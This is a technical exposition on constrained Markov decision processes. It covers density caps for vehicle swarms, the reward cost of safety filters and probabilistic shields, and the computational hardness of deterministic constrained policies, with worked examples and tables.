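El Chamie and Açıkmeşe test the method on a swarm of vehicles in a three-by-three grid. Each vehicle can try to move up, down, left or right, or stay put, but the environment may move it somewhere else. All the vehicles start in cell 6, which has no effective cap and gives no reward. Cell 4, on the other side of the centre cell (cell 5), gives the highest reward.

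| Cells | Reward per step | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 3 | 0.2 |

At the final step, only cell 4 gives a reward, which is again 10. The unconstrained policy sends the swarm straight through the centre, where the density reaches 0.8, 16 times the cap. After five iterations the whole swarm is in cell 4, although that cell's cap allows only half of it. The computed policy keeps the density within every cap at every step.

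El Chamie and Açıkmeşe plot the unconstrained optimal reward, the floor from the linear programs and the projected policy's reward. The projected policy earns more than the floor and comes closer to the unconstrained optimum. But the unconstrained policy breaks the caps, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the remaining gap is due to the caps themselves.

The caps alone show that the cost of the constraint is large. The best admissible distribution has half the swarm in cell 4, 5% in cell 5 and the rest in cells that pay 3. It earns

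$$0.5\times10+0.05\times5+0.45\times3=6.6$$

per step. Once the unconstrained swarm has gathered in cell 4, it earns 10 per step, so no safe policy can match more than 66% of that. Comparing the computed policy with the safe optimum would show how much of the remaining shortfall is avoidable.

Some of it may well be. Cell 6 can hold the whole swarm, so every rule in $\mathcal C$ has to be safe when all the vehicles are there. At most 40% of them may move to cell 3, 20% to cell 9 and 5% to the centre, so at least 35% must stay in cell 6, which earns no reward. This limit is unavoidable at the first step, when the whole swarm is in cell 6, but the method keeps applying it after most of the vehicles have left.

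### How far the floor can fall below the safe optimum

A two-state example shows that the reward gap can reach its largest possible value. State A gives a reward of 1 per step and has a cap of 0.5, and vehicles cannot leave it. State B gives no reward and has no effective cap. All vehicles start in B, and the only decision is what share $q$ of the vehicles in B should move to A.

One admissible distribution has half the swarm in each state. After a move, A would hold $0.5+0.5q$, which is within the cap only if $q=0$. The set $\mathcal C$ therefore contains only the rule under which no agent ever moves. The method returns a policy that earns 0, and projection cannot improve it because there is no other rule in the set. A better policy moves half the swarm at the first step and none after that. It earns 0.5 at each later step, or $0.5(H-1)$ in total, and no safe policy can earn more.

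Over 11 steps, the safe optimum is 5 and the floor is 0. No safe policy can earn less than 0, so the method has found the worst safe policy. Using the unconstrained optimum, 10, as the upper bound would show only that the gap between the safe optimum and the floor is at most 10.

The result depends heavily on where the swarm starts. If a share $a\le0.5$ starts in A, the reward gap is $(0.5-a)(H-1)$. The gap is zero when A starts at its cap, $a=0.5$, which is the case the rule has to allow for.

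The gap also shrinks if vehicles leave A of their own accord. Suppose a fixed share of those in A returns to B at every step. Up to a limit of 50%, the method can then let the same share of B's vehicles move the other way:

| Share leaving A per step | Largest share allowed from B to A | Reward from the method, 11 steps | Safe optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.52 | 5 |
| 10% | 10% | 3.21 | 5 |
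| 25% | 25% | 4.50 | 5 |
| 50% | 50% | 5 | 5 |

When 10% leave A, it fills gradually towards its cap, and the gap stays below 2 however long the process runs. The gap grows by 0.5 per step when nobody leaves. The method therefore does worst when the capped states are hard to leave.

### The exact optimum from a known start

El Chamie and Açıkmeşe write that finding optimal policies in the broader class of randomised policies can take a great deal of computation, and that no algorithm was previously known for the general case. But if the starting distribution is known, a single linear program finds an optimal safe policy exactly.

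The caps are not convex in the action probabilities because these multiply one another. The distribution at step 3, for instance, is $M(\pi_2)M(\pi_1)p_1$. The program therefore uses the occupancy measure $x_t(s,a)$ for each step $t$ instead:

$$\max_{x\ge0}\ \sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_{s,a}x_t(s,a)\,r_t(s,a)$$

subject to

$$\sum_a x_1(s,a)=p_1(s),\qquad \sum_a x_{t+1}(s',a)=\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,x_t(s,a),\qquad \sum_a x_t(s,a)\le d(s).$$

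The first equation sets where the swarm starts, the second describes how it moves from one step to the next, and the inequality limits the share of the swarm in each state at each step. At the last step, the reward is the same for every action.

The occupancy measures of every safe policy satisfy these conditions. Conversely, any solution can be turned into a policy by dividing each $x_t(s,a)$ by the total for its state, as in the linear program for budgets. That policy respects every cap and earns the reward in the objective, so the maximum is the safe optimum.

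In the example with A and B over three steps, let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the shares of the whole swarm that move at the first and second steps. A holds $m_1$ at step 2 and $m_1+m_2$ at step 3. The program maximises $2m_1+m_2$ subject to $m_1\le0.5$ and $m_1+m_2\le0.5$. The solution is $m_1=0.5$ and $m_2=0$, with a total reward of 1.

Janak's doctoral dissertation, *Safety Constraints In Control Systems* (2025), gives a linear program of this kind. Chen and Ames (2019), in *Duality between density function and value function*, apply the same idea to continuous systems. They show that the density of states is the dual of the value function, and use this to handle constraints that are hard to enforce on the value function directly.

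The exact program isn't especially large either. For the nine-cell swarm, it has 45 unknowns per step, though all the steps must be solved at once. The max-min method solves a separate program of about 145 unknowns at each step, so its saving in computation is modest at best. The main reason to use the max-min method is therefore uncertainty about the start.

### What safety from any start is worth

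The best policy for a known starting distribution can violate the safety constraints from a slightly different one. In the example, it moves half of B's vehicles to A at the first step. If 10% of the swarm is already in A, this brings A to 55%, above its cap. The max-min policy stays within the cap. It also remains safe if a disturbance rearranges the swarm halfway through, as long as the new distribution is admissible. El Chamie and Açıkmeşe point out that the designer can compute the max-min policy offline, before knowing where the vehicles will be.

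Partial knowledge of the starting distribution can recover much of the reward. Suppose the designer knows that at most 20% of the swarm starts in A. A first rule that moves 37.5% of B's vehicles is then safe, because $0.2+0.375\times0.8=0.5$. If every vehicle starts in B, this policy earns 3.75 over 11 steps, compared with 5 for the exact optimum and 0 for the original method. If the operator can measure the starting distribution before the run, solving the exact program at that point loses no reward.

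Sometimes $\mathcal C$ is empty and the method returns no policy. A state that the swarm never needs to visit can cause this. If the example also had a state G, with a cap of 1, whose occupants must all move to A at the next step, a swarm that starts entirely in G would be admissible but would break the cap on A one step later. No policy can prevent this, so $\mathcal C$ is empty and the method fails even for a swarm that starts in B and can never reach G. Setting G's cap to 0 excludes starts in G and makes the method work again.

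$\mathcal C$ can be empty even when every admissible start has a safe policy. Suppose there are two depots, each with room for half a fleet of vans. No van leaves a depot, and every van on the road must enter one at the next step. If half the fleet is in the first depot and half is on the road, all the vans on the road must go to the second. If half the fleet is in the second depot instead, the vans on the road must all go to the first. No single policy is safe for both starts, so $\mathcal C$ is empty.

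Akshay, Genest and Vyas (2018), in *Distribution-based objectives for Markov Decision Processes*, study two related questions about keeping the distribution within a given set forever. Existential safety means that at least one starting distribution in the set has a strategy that does this, and universal safety means that every starting distribution in the set has one. The two-depot example satisfies universal safety because each starting distribution may use a different strategy, even though $\mathcal C$ is empty.

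The solver will then report that $\mathcal C$ is empty, because the inequalities that define it have no solution. $\mathcal C$ cannot be empty if every vehicle can reliably stay where it is, because staying keeps every admissible distribution unchanged. But staying may be the only rule in $\mathcal C$, as in the example with A and B. If the caps add up to less than 1, no distribution is admissible, so there is no safe policy from any starting distribution.

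### Processes with no final step

El Chamie and Açıkmeşe left the infinite horizon to future work and suggested an algorithm similar to value iteration, the standard method of repeating the backward step until the values converge. Four years later, El Chamie, Yu and colleagues returned to the subject in a longer journal article, *Controlled Markov Processes With Safety State Constraints* (2019).

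One way to extend the guarantee uses only the finite-horizon results. Pick any rule $\pi_\infty$ in $\mathcal C$, and suppose that the vehicles follow it forever with discount factor $\gamma<1$. Its values solve the linear equations

$$U_\infty=r(\pi_\infty)+\gamma\,M(\pi_\infty)^{\top}U_\infty.$$

The designer can use $U_\infty$ as the final reward and run the max-min calculation backward for any number of steps, multiplying $U_{t+1}$ by $\gamma$ each time. The resulting policy follows the computed rules for those steps and $\pi_\infty$ afterwards. It respects the caps forever from any admissible start, and its exact discounted reward is $p_1\cdot U_1$.

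Here the best policy may have to depend on more than the current state, whereas under a budget on expected total cost some memoryless policy is always optimal. In the example with A and B, a memoryless policy moves the same share $q$ of B's vehicles at every step, and any positive share eventually fills A beyond its cap. With $q=0.01$ this happens after 69 moves. The only safe memoryless policy therefore moves no vehicles and earns nothing, while moving half the swarm once earns 0.5 at every later step.

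More complicated processes can need much more than one change of rule. *MDPs as Distribution Transformers* (2023) shows that even in simple examples, staying within a set of safe distributions can require infinite memory and randomisation. The basic safety problem is also at least as hard as the Skolem problem, which asks whether a sequence defined by a linear recurrence ever reaches zero. The paper's method therefore searches inside the safe set for a region that is defined by affine inequalities and that the process never leaves. The set $X$ is such a region for the rules in $\mathcal C$, but a smaller region around the actual start can permit rules that $\mathcal C$ excludes.

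Janak also studies the reverse problem of finding every safe starting distribution for a fixed policy. The standard algorithm begins with all the distributions that respect the caps. It then removes those that break a cap after one step, after two steps and so on, until none are left to remove. The algorithm never finishes on one of Janak's examples, which has four states and a cap of 0.5 on state 3. Vehicles in state 1 move to state 2 or 3, those in state 2 move to state 1, and those in states 3 and 4 swap places at every step.

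Vehicles in states 1 and 4 all move to states 2 and 3, and those in states 2 and 3 all move to states 1 and 4. Eventually, almost all vehicles alternate between states 3 and 4. If the two pairs begin with unequal shares, the larger group will exceed the cap on state 3 at every other step in the long run. A start is safe forever only if exactly half the swarm is in states 1 and 4. The standard algorithm approaches the set of safe starts without reaching it, because for any number of steps, some unequal starts stay within the cap that long and break it later. Janak's version first calculates where the process ends up in the long run, and finds the exact set immediately.

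When the policy is also free to vary, Janak uses polynomials to approximate the set of starts from which at least one policy can stay within the caps forever. The approximation always contains the true set, so every policy eventually breaks a cap if it begins from a start outside the approximation. Some starts inside it may also be unsafe.

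## What a safety filter costs in reward

A safety filter, which researchers in formal verification call a shield, checks each action that a policy proposes and replaces it if it is unsafe. The filter keeps the agent safe whatever the policy proposes, so the policy can be a neural network that is unverified or still learning. But overriding a policy's choices may lower its reward. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that when failure must never happen, a good enough filter still allows the highest reward that any safe policy can earn. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that when some risk of failure is acceptable, no filter can both keep every policy safe and leave every safe policy unchanged.

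### How a filter overrides actions

If an agent must never enter a failure state, it must also avoid states from which failure is inevitable, so checking only the next state for failure is not enough. A car speeding towards a wall may not have crashed yet but may already be too close to stop. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, give a three-state example in which one step leads to a state where every action causes a failure. A filter that looks one step ahead allows that step. A filter that looks ten steps ahead has the same problem when the inevitable failure is more than ten steps away.

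The filter therefore has to keep the agent among states from which it can stay safe forever. Oh and colleagues use the largest such set, $\Omega^*$. With finitely many states, one can find it by starting with all states that are not failures, removing every state in which each action might lead outside the set, and repeating until there is nothing left to remove. The safe actions in a state are those that cannot lead out of $\Omega^*$:

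$$\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s)=\{a:\ P(s'\mid s,a)=0\ \text{ for every } s'\notin\Omega^*\}.$$

A least-restrictive filter $\phi$ leaves safe proposed actions unchanged and replaces unsafe ones. The replacement can be any safe action. For example, some filters switch to a fallback controller that brakes, while others project the proposed action onto the boundary of the safe set, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) describes.

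### When the filter costs no reward

Oh and colleagues treat the filter as part of the environment. An agent that proposes $a$ in state $s$ receives the reward for $\phi(s,a)$ and moves as if it had chosen $\phi(s,a)$, so it needs no information about the filter.

Suppose a policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible total in this filtered problem, from every state in $\Omega^*$. The theorem states that the policy and filter together never fail and satisfy

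$$V^{\text{filtered}}(s)\ \ge\ V^*(s)-\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every } s\in\Omega^*,$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the safe optimum from $s$ when the probability of failure must be zero. The theorem requires discounting, bounded rewards, a non-empty $\Omega^*$ and a start inside it. The rewards, transition probabilities and filter must not change over time, and the filter must be least restrictive.

The proof compares one step of the standard optimality equation in the two problems:

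$$\max_{a}\Big\{r(s,\phi(s,a))+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,\phi(s,a))V(s')\Big\}=\max_{a\in\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')\Big\}.$$

The filter turns every proposal into a safe action and leaves safe proposals unchanged, so the Bellman equations for the two problems take the maximum over the same actions. Because $\gamma<1$, each equation has only one solution $V$, and the two problems have the same optimal values. A policy earns the same total in the filtered problem as it earns with the filter in the real one. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal in the filtered problem, when run with the filter, is therefore within $\varepsilon$ of the safe optimum in the real one.

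The filter has to stay in place after training. If the van must never break a parcel, the filter replaces every proposal with waiting. All three proposals then earn 0, so the van may learn to propose the fast route every time, which would break half its parcels if the filter were removed.

### Adding a filter after training

The theorem does not cover adding a filter to a policy that was optimal without it. Suppose a van has learned to reach its customer over an unsafe bridge, although there is a safe detour. The filter makes the van wait at the bridge, but the policy proposes crossing again at every step, so the van waits forever. A van trained with the filter would have received no reward for proposing the bridge, and could have learned to take the detour.

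Parking simulations by Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, show the same problem. The car could park in any of four places, but in half of the 100 runs a wall blocked the side that its policy preferred at first. In those 50 runs, a filter that followed only the preferred plan stopped the car near the wall, so it never parked. Jun and Joa's filter considers all four plans and looks for a feasible path that the policy as a whole rates as likely. It parked the car in 98 or 99 of the 100 runs, depending on how far ahead it planned, without a collision.

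They also bound how much reward a fixed policy can lose when a filter changes its actions. Let $\bar\delta$ be the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the filtered and original action probabilities in any state. Let $A_{\max}$ be the most that a single action can raise or lower the original policy's expected total. Their bound on the loss is

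$$\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma A_{\max}\sqrt{\bar\delta}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, $A_{\max}=1$ and $\bar\delta=0.01$, this is 1,400. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 100, so the bound is useless. The performance difference lemma directly gives a bound of $\sqrt2A_{\max}\sqrt{\bar\delta}/(1-\gamma)$, which is only about 14. The lemma's bound also holds when $\gamma$ is below one half, where Jun and Joa's formula can understate the loss.

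Neither formula helps if the filter ever chooses an action that the original policy never takes, because $\bar\delta$ is then infinite. Both measure the loss relative to the original policy's reward. If that policy is unsafe, its reward may be higher than the safe optimum.

### Tests in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested filtering on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of test problems. In the Goal task, the car drives to a fixed point while avoiding four pillars and a surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it follows a circle as fast as possible without crossing the wall. The researchers ran each method with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

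The researchers built two filters from a learned fallback policy and a learned estimate of how safe each state is. The value-based filter relies on the estimate. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and accepts the action only if the car nearly stops within 100 steps without a failure. The researchers trained the task policies with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm. For comparison, they also ran CPO, which limits expected cost, and SAC without a filter, ending each SAC episode at the first violation.

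| Method | Violations on Goal | Violations on Circle | Return on Goal | Return on Circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout-based filter | None | None | High | Highest |
| Value-based filter | Some | Some | High | Lower |
| SAC without a filter | Second most | Most | High | Lower |
| CPO | Most | Second most | Much lower | Almost none |

CPO learned more slowly. With further training, it matched the other methods on Goal and the two lower ones on Circle.

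Neither filter meets the theorem's conditions. The value-based filter makes mistakes, so the car still had some violations. The rollout-based filter is safe, but it can reject a safe action only because the learned fallback policy cannot stop the car afterwards. The safe optimum is unknown in both tasks, so matching SAC does not show that a policy's reward gap is small. On Circle, however, the rollout-based result shows that a safe policy can earn more than the value-based filter did.

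The comparison also leaves out the two million steps used to train the filters' safety policy, and the violation counts cover only the later training on each task. A designer can reuse a filter across many tasks with the same car and the same failures, because the filter does not depend on the reward.

### Filters that block too much

A filter that blocks more than necessary can lose all the reward. In a second example by Miller and colleagues, a system switches between a trusted backup controller and an untrusted one, and earns 1 whenever it uses the untrusted one. There are two safe states:

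| State | Backup controller | Untrusted controller |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Stays at the start | Moves to the second state |
| Second state | Causes a failure | Returns to the start |

Using the untrusted controller at every step is safe and earns $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 with $\gamma=0.99$. A common filter design restricts the system to states from which the backup controller can keep it safe. Here only the start state qualifies, so the filter always uses the backup and earns 0. The largest safe set contains both states. A least-restrictive filter would allow either controller at the start and override the *backup* in the second state.

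The cautious filter blocks only one safe action in one state, yet it loses all the reward. Blocking nearly as few actions as the least restrictive filter therefore doesn't guarantee any reward. Oh and colleagues recommend using the most permissive filter available, but their theorem gives no bound for a filter that is slightly too strict.

Let $\Omega$ be a smaller set in which the agent can stay forever, and suppose the filter blocks exactly the actions that might lead out of it. Their proof then shows that the best filtered policy earns $V_\Omega$, the most that any policy confined to $\Omega$ can earn. This policy's reward gap is $V^*-V_\Omega$, and more training cannot reduce it. Wachi and Sui's guarantee, which compares the agent only with policies inside the certified region, has the same limitation.

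Miller and colleagues measured the effect in simulations that again rewarded use of the untrusted controller. In three versions of a cruise-control problem, a filter based on the backup controller's safe set used the untrusted controller 12% to 19% of the time, while a switching policy they trained to maximise this use reached 54% to 72%. On a steering problem with obstacles, the filter used it more often (76% to 78%) than the trained policy did (49% to 54%). They conclude that training found a safe policy there but not an optimal one. The steering filter checked only for upcoming failures, which does not guarantee safety.

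The switching policy has no separate filter. It is trained with a large negative reward for every unsafe state. Consider a deterministic problem with $n$ states, rewards between 0 and $r_{\max}$, and a penalty of $r_{\max}/(\gamma^n(1-\gamma))$. If an optimal policy for the changed rewards has a non-negative total, it is provably also an optimal safe policy for the original rewards. With 1,000 states, $\gamma=0.99$ and a maximum reward of 1, the penalty is about 2.3 million. The theorem applies only to an exactly optimal policy, so a partly trained one may still be unsafe.

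### When the constraint allows some risk

Heck and colleagues study a limit $\nu$ on the probability of ever failing. Their shields use the path so far, the action probabilities the agent used along it, and the probabilities it now proposes. Suppose the limit on the probability of breaking a parcel is 0.2. A filter that receives only the chosen route and either allows or blocks it has to block the fast route, so the van earns at most 4. A filter that also receives the van's probabilities can allow the mixture of routes that earns 5.5.

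Even so, no shield can both make every policy safe and leave every safe policy unchanged. In the paper's example, a fair coin toss sends the agent left or right. On either side, it can take a safe action or a risky one that always leads to failure, and the probability of failure may not exceed 0.5.

A policy that takes the risky action only on the left fails half the time, so it is safe. A shield that leaves safe policies unchanged must therefore allow the risky action on the left and, by the same reasoning, on the right. But then a policy that takes the risky action on both sides also passes unchanged, and it always fails. When the agent is on the left, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done on the right. Heck and colleagues extend the example to every limit strictly between 0 and 1.

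To see what this means for reward, suppose that the risky action earns 10 on the left and 4 on the right, while the safe actions earn nothing. The safe optimum is 5, from taking the risk only on the left. The table compares shields by the best policy that each leaves unchanged and by the highest failure probability that it permits:

| Shield | Risky action allowed on the left | Risky action allowed on the right | Best reward | Highest failure probability |
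|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | Never | Never | 0 | 0 |
| Saturated, favouring the right | Never | Always | 2 | 0.5 |
| Saturated, evenly split | Up to half the time | Up to half the time | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Saturated, favouring the left | Always | Never | 5 | 0.5 |
| Optimistic | Always | Always | 7 | 1 |

An optimistic shield assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible wherever the shield lacks information, including in the future. It never blocks a safe policy, but it lets some unsafe ones through. A pessimistic shield assumes that the agent acts as dangerously as possible in those situations. It guarantees safety but may also block safe policies.

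Heck and colleagues illustrate the calculation with three stages, each carrying a 10% risk of failure. The agent can avoid the risk in the first two stages but not in the third, and the limit is 0.2. Suppose the agent chooses to take the first risk with probability one half. The optimistic shield allows this choice because the probability of failure is 0.145 if the agent avoids the second risk. The pessimistic shield blocks it because the probability rises to 0.2305 if the agent takes the second risk. If the agent avoided the first risk instead, even the worst continuation would fail with probability only 0.19, so the pessimistic shield would not restrict its later choices.

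A saturated shield is safe, but allowing even one more policy would make it unsafe. Such a shield always exists, and a problem can have many. As the table shows, they can earn very different amounts of reward.

### What the shields allowed in practice

A saturated shield can be hard to find directly, so Heck and colleagues build shields from records of an agent's choices. They start by allowing only the safest actions, then add recorded choices one at a time, keeping each addition only if the worst policy that the shield allows still meets the limit. The shield approaches a saturated one, but which one depends on the order of the additions, because an early choice that earns little reward can use up so much of the allowed risk that a better one is later rejected.

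The same method works while the agent is running if the shield changes only between episodes. Changing it at every step is unsafe. In the coin-toss example, a shield that updated immediately would accept the risky action on the left in some runs and on the right in others, and the agent would always fail.

They tested the shields on a small corridor with a pit, a power-management problem and two drone-delivery grids. These are the results for agents that maximised reward without regard to safety, with a failure limit of 0.2. The classical shield allows only the safest actions, and the constructed shield learned from a million recorded steps:

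| Problem | Failure probability, no shield | Actions allowed, classical | Actions allowed, constructed | Failure probability, constructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.125 | 2.0% | 96.8% | 0.125 |
| Power management | 0.479 | 77.1% | 90.8% | 0.097 |
| Smaller drone grid | 0.240 | 20.7% | 65.6% | 0.200 |
| Larger drone grid | 0.912 | 16.0% | 74.3% | 0.200 |

The corridor agent already met the limit, yet the classical shield blocked 98% of its actions. The constructed shield blocked the same share when the limit was 0.05. The pessimistic shield was about as strict as the classical one throughout. With the optimistic shield, the agent on the larger drone grid failed with probability 0.586, almost three times the limit there.

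Heck and colleagues do not report rewards. The share of allowed actions is a poor substitute because blocking a single action can eliminate all the reward, as in the two-controller example, and blocking many unimportant actions may not reduce it at all.

### Why the two theorems are compatible

Oh and colleagues require the probability of failure to be exactly zero, and note that this is a CMDP with a budget of zero. Heck and colleagues show that their impossibility result no longer holds in that case, because the classical shield is safe and doesn't change any safe policy. When no risk is acceptable anywhere, a filter can check each action without knowing what the agent would do elsewhere. When the budget is positive, all the branches share it, so the filter does need to know, and backward induction fails for the same reason.

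The impossibility theorem also concerns every safe policy, whereas earning the safe optimum requires only that the filter leave one optimal safe policy unchanged. Heck and colleagues' proofs show that every safe policy passes unchanged through some saturated shield. A shield can therefore preserve the safe optimum even when some risk is allowed, but the designer has to choose it with the reward in mind. If the two risky rewards in the coin-toss example were swapped, the shield that favours the left would earn 2 instead of 5.

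The agent can remove this difficulty by announcing how it will divide the risk. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) adds the remaining risk allowance to the state. With each action, the agent assigns an allowance to every possible next state. The average of these allowances, weighted by the transition probabilities, must not exceed the current allowance, and each must be at least the lowest failure probability achievable from its state.

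In the coin-toss example, the agent starts with an allowance of 0.5 and can assign 1 to the left and 0 to the right. It may then take the risky action on the left and earn 5. If the rewards were swapped, it would assign 0 to the left and 1 to the right, so the same shield works for any reward. The method is safe throughout training, and finding the best safe policy reduces to finding the best policy in the enlarged problem. If the designer has only upper estimates of the lowest failure probabilities, the reward approaches the safe optimum as the estimates improve.

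This method requires known transition probabilities, at least for the parts of the problem that affect safety. In *ProSh*, Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) use a learned estimate of future cost instead. Their bound on the expected cost depends on the estimate's accuracy, and they show that their method preserves optimality in deterministic environments.

### A perfect filter can still leave little reward

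Oh and colleagues describe the trade-off between safety and performance as "not inherent". Their theorem supports this for the filter, but the reward lost to the constraint itself remains lost. When no breakage is acceptable, the most the van can safely earn is 0, even with a least-restrictive filter. The filter would block the slow route even if it broke only one parcel in a billion.

In some problems, no state is completely safe. If a drone faces wind gusts of unlimited strength, every action may carry a tiny risk of a crash. $\Omega^*$ is then empty and the theorem does not apply, so engineers usually assume a maximum disturbance. The guarantee holds only while the wind does not exceed that maximum. Raising the maximum covers stronger gusts but can shrink $\Omega^*$ and lower the safe optimum.

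## Deterministic policies and limits on the chance of failure

The best safe policy for the van chooses at random between two routes, which a designer may not accept. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. A deterministic policy is easier to predict, but it can earn much less than the safe optimum, and finding the best one can be very hard. Similar difficulties arise when the constraint limits the chance that a run exceeds its budget, even if the agent may randomise.

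### What a ban on randomising costs

With a budget of 0.2, the best deterministic safe policy is the slow route, which earns 4, while the best lottery earns 5.5. If the slow route is closed, the van can still earn 4 by taking the fast route on a random 40% of trips, but a deterministic safe policy has to wait every time and earns 0. So the best deterministic safe policy is not guaranteed any positive ratio.

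The loss has a simple upper bound when there is one budget. Some optimal policy then mixes at most two deterministic policies. Suppose it follows the higher-cost one, which earns $V_2$, with probability $w$, and otherwise the lower-cost one, which earns $V_1$. The lower-cost policy must be safe, because the average cost is within the budget. The best deterministic safe policy therefore falls short of the safe optimum by at most

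$$V^*-V_1=w\,(V_2-V_1).$$

For the van this is $0.25\times6=1.5$, and with the slow route closed it is $0.4\times10=4$. Both are the exact losses.

A deterministic policy can sometimes imitate a lottery. If four trips share a budget of 0.8, the van can use the whole budget by taking the slow route three times and the fast route once, on a fixed timetable. It then earns 22, an average of 5.5 per trip. If it rains on a quarter of days and rain has no effect on the roads, the van can also imitate the lottery by taking the fast route only when it rains. Both policies need to know either the trip number or the weather, so a van that must do the same thing on every trip still earns 4 per trip.

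Lotteries don't increase the expected reward when every run must stay within the budget. Every outcome of a lottery must then be safe, so the agent can do at least as well by always choosing the outcome with the highest expected reward. McMahan and Zhu (2023) prove this in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* for the case where the running total of costs may never exceed the budget.

### Small budget cuts can be expensive

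The best reward without lotteries rises in jumps as the budget grows:

| Budget | Best deterministic safe policy | Best safe policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.10 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.20 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 0.49 | 4 | 9.85 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 10 |

The safe optimum in the last column is concave in the budget, but the deterministic optimum is not, so the bound on the loss from a smaller budget fails for deterministic policies. Suppose the budget is cut from 0.50 to 0.49. With waiting as the strictly safe policy, the bound on the loss is $\frac{0.01}{0.5}\times10=0.2$. A van that may randomise loses 0.15, but a van restricted to deterministic policies loses 6.

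McMahan and Zhu prove that, under their stricter constraint, the optimum is discontinuous in the costs and budgets but continuous in the rewards. The same is true of deterministic policies under a limit on expected cost. A small error in a cost can make the best policy unsafe, but an equally small error in a reward only slightly changes each policy's total reward.

### Which problems are hard

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in the class NP. Nobody knows such an algorithm, and none exists unless P = NP. The table gives the difficulty of finding exact solutions when the transition probabilities are known:

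| Constraint | Randomised policies | Deterministic policies |
|---|---|---|
| One limit on expected cost | A linear program finds the best | The best is NP-hard to find |
| Several limits on expected cost | A linear program finds the best | Even a safe one is NP-hard to find |
| One budget for every run | The best is NP-hard to find | The best is NP-hard to find |
| Several budgets for every run | Even a safe one is NP-hard to find | Even a safe one is NP-hard to find |
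| Limit on the chance that a run's total cost exceeds a budget | Even a safe one is NP-hard to find | Even a safe one is NP-hard to find |

In 2000, Feinberg proved the hardness result for a single limit on expected cost. *Hamiltonian cycles and subsets of discounted occupational measures* (2018) describes how the proof turns the question of whether a network has a Hamiltonian cycle into a constrained decision process. A Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip that visits every node exactly once, and deciding whether one exists is NP-complete.

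In a simplified version, a van drives around a network of $n$ depots, always leaving a given depot by the same road. It starts at depot 1, and each visit there has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, both discounted by $\gamma$. If the van returns every $k$ steps, its total reward and total cost are both $1/(1-\gamma^k)$. The budget is $1/(1-\gamma^n)$. Round trips of fewer than $n$ steps bring the van back too often and exceed the budget. A tour of all $n$ depots uses the budget exactly, and a van that never returns earns only 1. Finding the best safe policy therefore shows whether a full tour exists.

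With $\gamma=0.9$ and 100 depots, the full tour earns only about 0.00003 more than never returning. So although this argument shows that the exact optimum is hard to find, a nearly optimal policy might still be easy to find.

*On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (2025) proves hardness for both finite and infinite horizons. Savas and colleagues prove that a related problem is NP-complete, that of deciding whether a deterministic policy can reach a goal with the highest possible probability while keeping the discounted cost below a given number.

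McMahan and Zhu instead use the knapsack problem, in which one picks the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Their decision process has one state and two actions, taking the next item or leaving it. Nothing in it is random, so a deterministic policy's expected cost is also its actual cost, and the argument covers both kinds of limit.

The knapsack problem also helps explain why adding a second constraint makes it hard to find even a safe policy. A minimum reward can be written as a budget constraint, so one constraint can limit the weight while the other requires a minimum value. Finding any policy that satisfies both then solves the knapsack problem. In such cases, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always return a safe policy when one exists, let alone one with a guaranteed reward.

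### Two ways to limit the chance of failure

The last row of the table concerns the chance that total cost exceeds a budget. A limit on the chance of ever entering an unsafe state is much easier to handle. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) adds one bit to the state to record whether the run has already failed, which turns the failure probability into an ordinary expected cost. If there are finitely many states, the linear program works again, and the extra bit at most doubles their number.

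Schmid and colleagues also treat continuous states. They find the right Lagrange multiplier by repeatedly halving an interval, then mix two deterministic policies. As with the van, strong duality can fail if the designer forbids mixing. Even the optimal policy may be undesirable, because once a run has failed, entering more unsafe states carries no further penalty.

To respect a limit on total cost, the agent has to keep track of the running total, which takes more than one bit because the number of possible totals can double at every step. In McMahan and Zhu's tests, an exact method that tracks every total took about a minute for only 15 steps. The problem becomes manageable if the costs are small whole numbers, because there are then few possible totals. Randomising doesn't make it easier to find a safe policy, because some deterministic policy that tracks the total achieves the lowest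 possible failure probability.

### Carrying the budget in the state

In *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), McMahan avoids the hardness results by allowing a small excess over the budget. The algorithm adds to each state $s$ a budget $b$ for the expected cost from that point on, much like the risk allowance of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues. With each action $a$, the agent assigns a budget $b_{s'}$ to every possible next state, subject to

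$$c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,b_{s'}\le b.$$

The agent can then plan each branch separately, so backward induction works.

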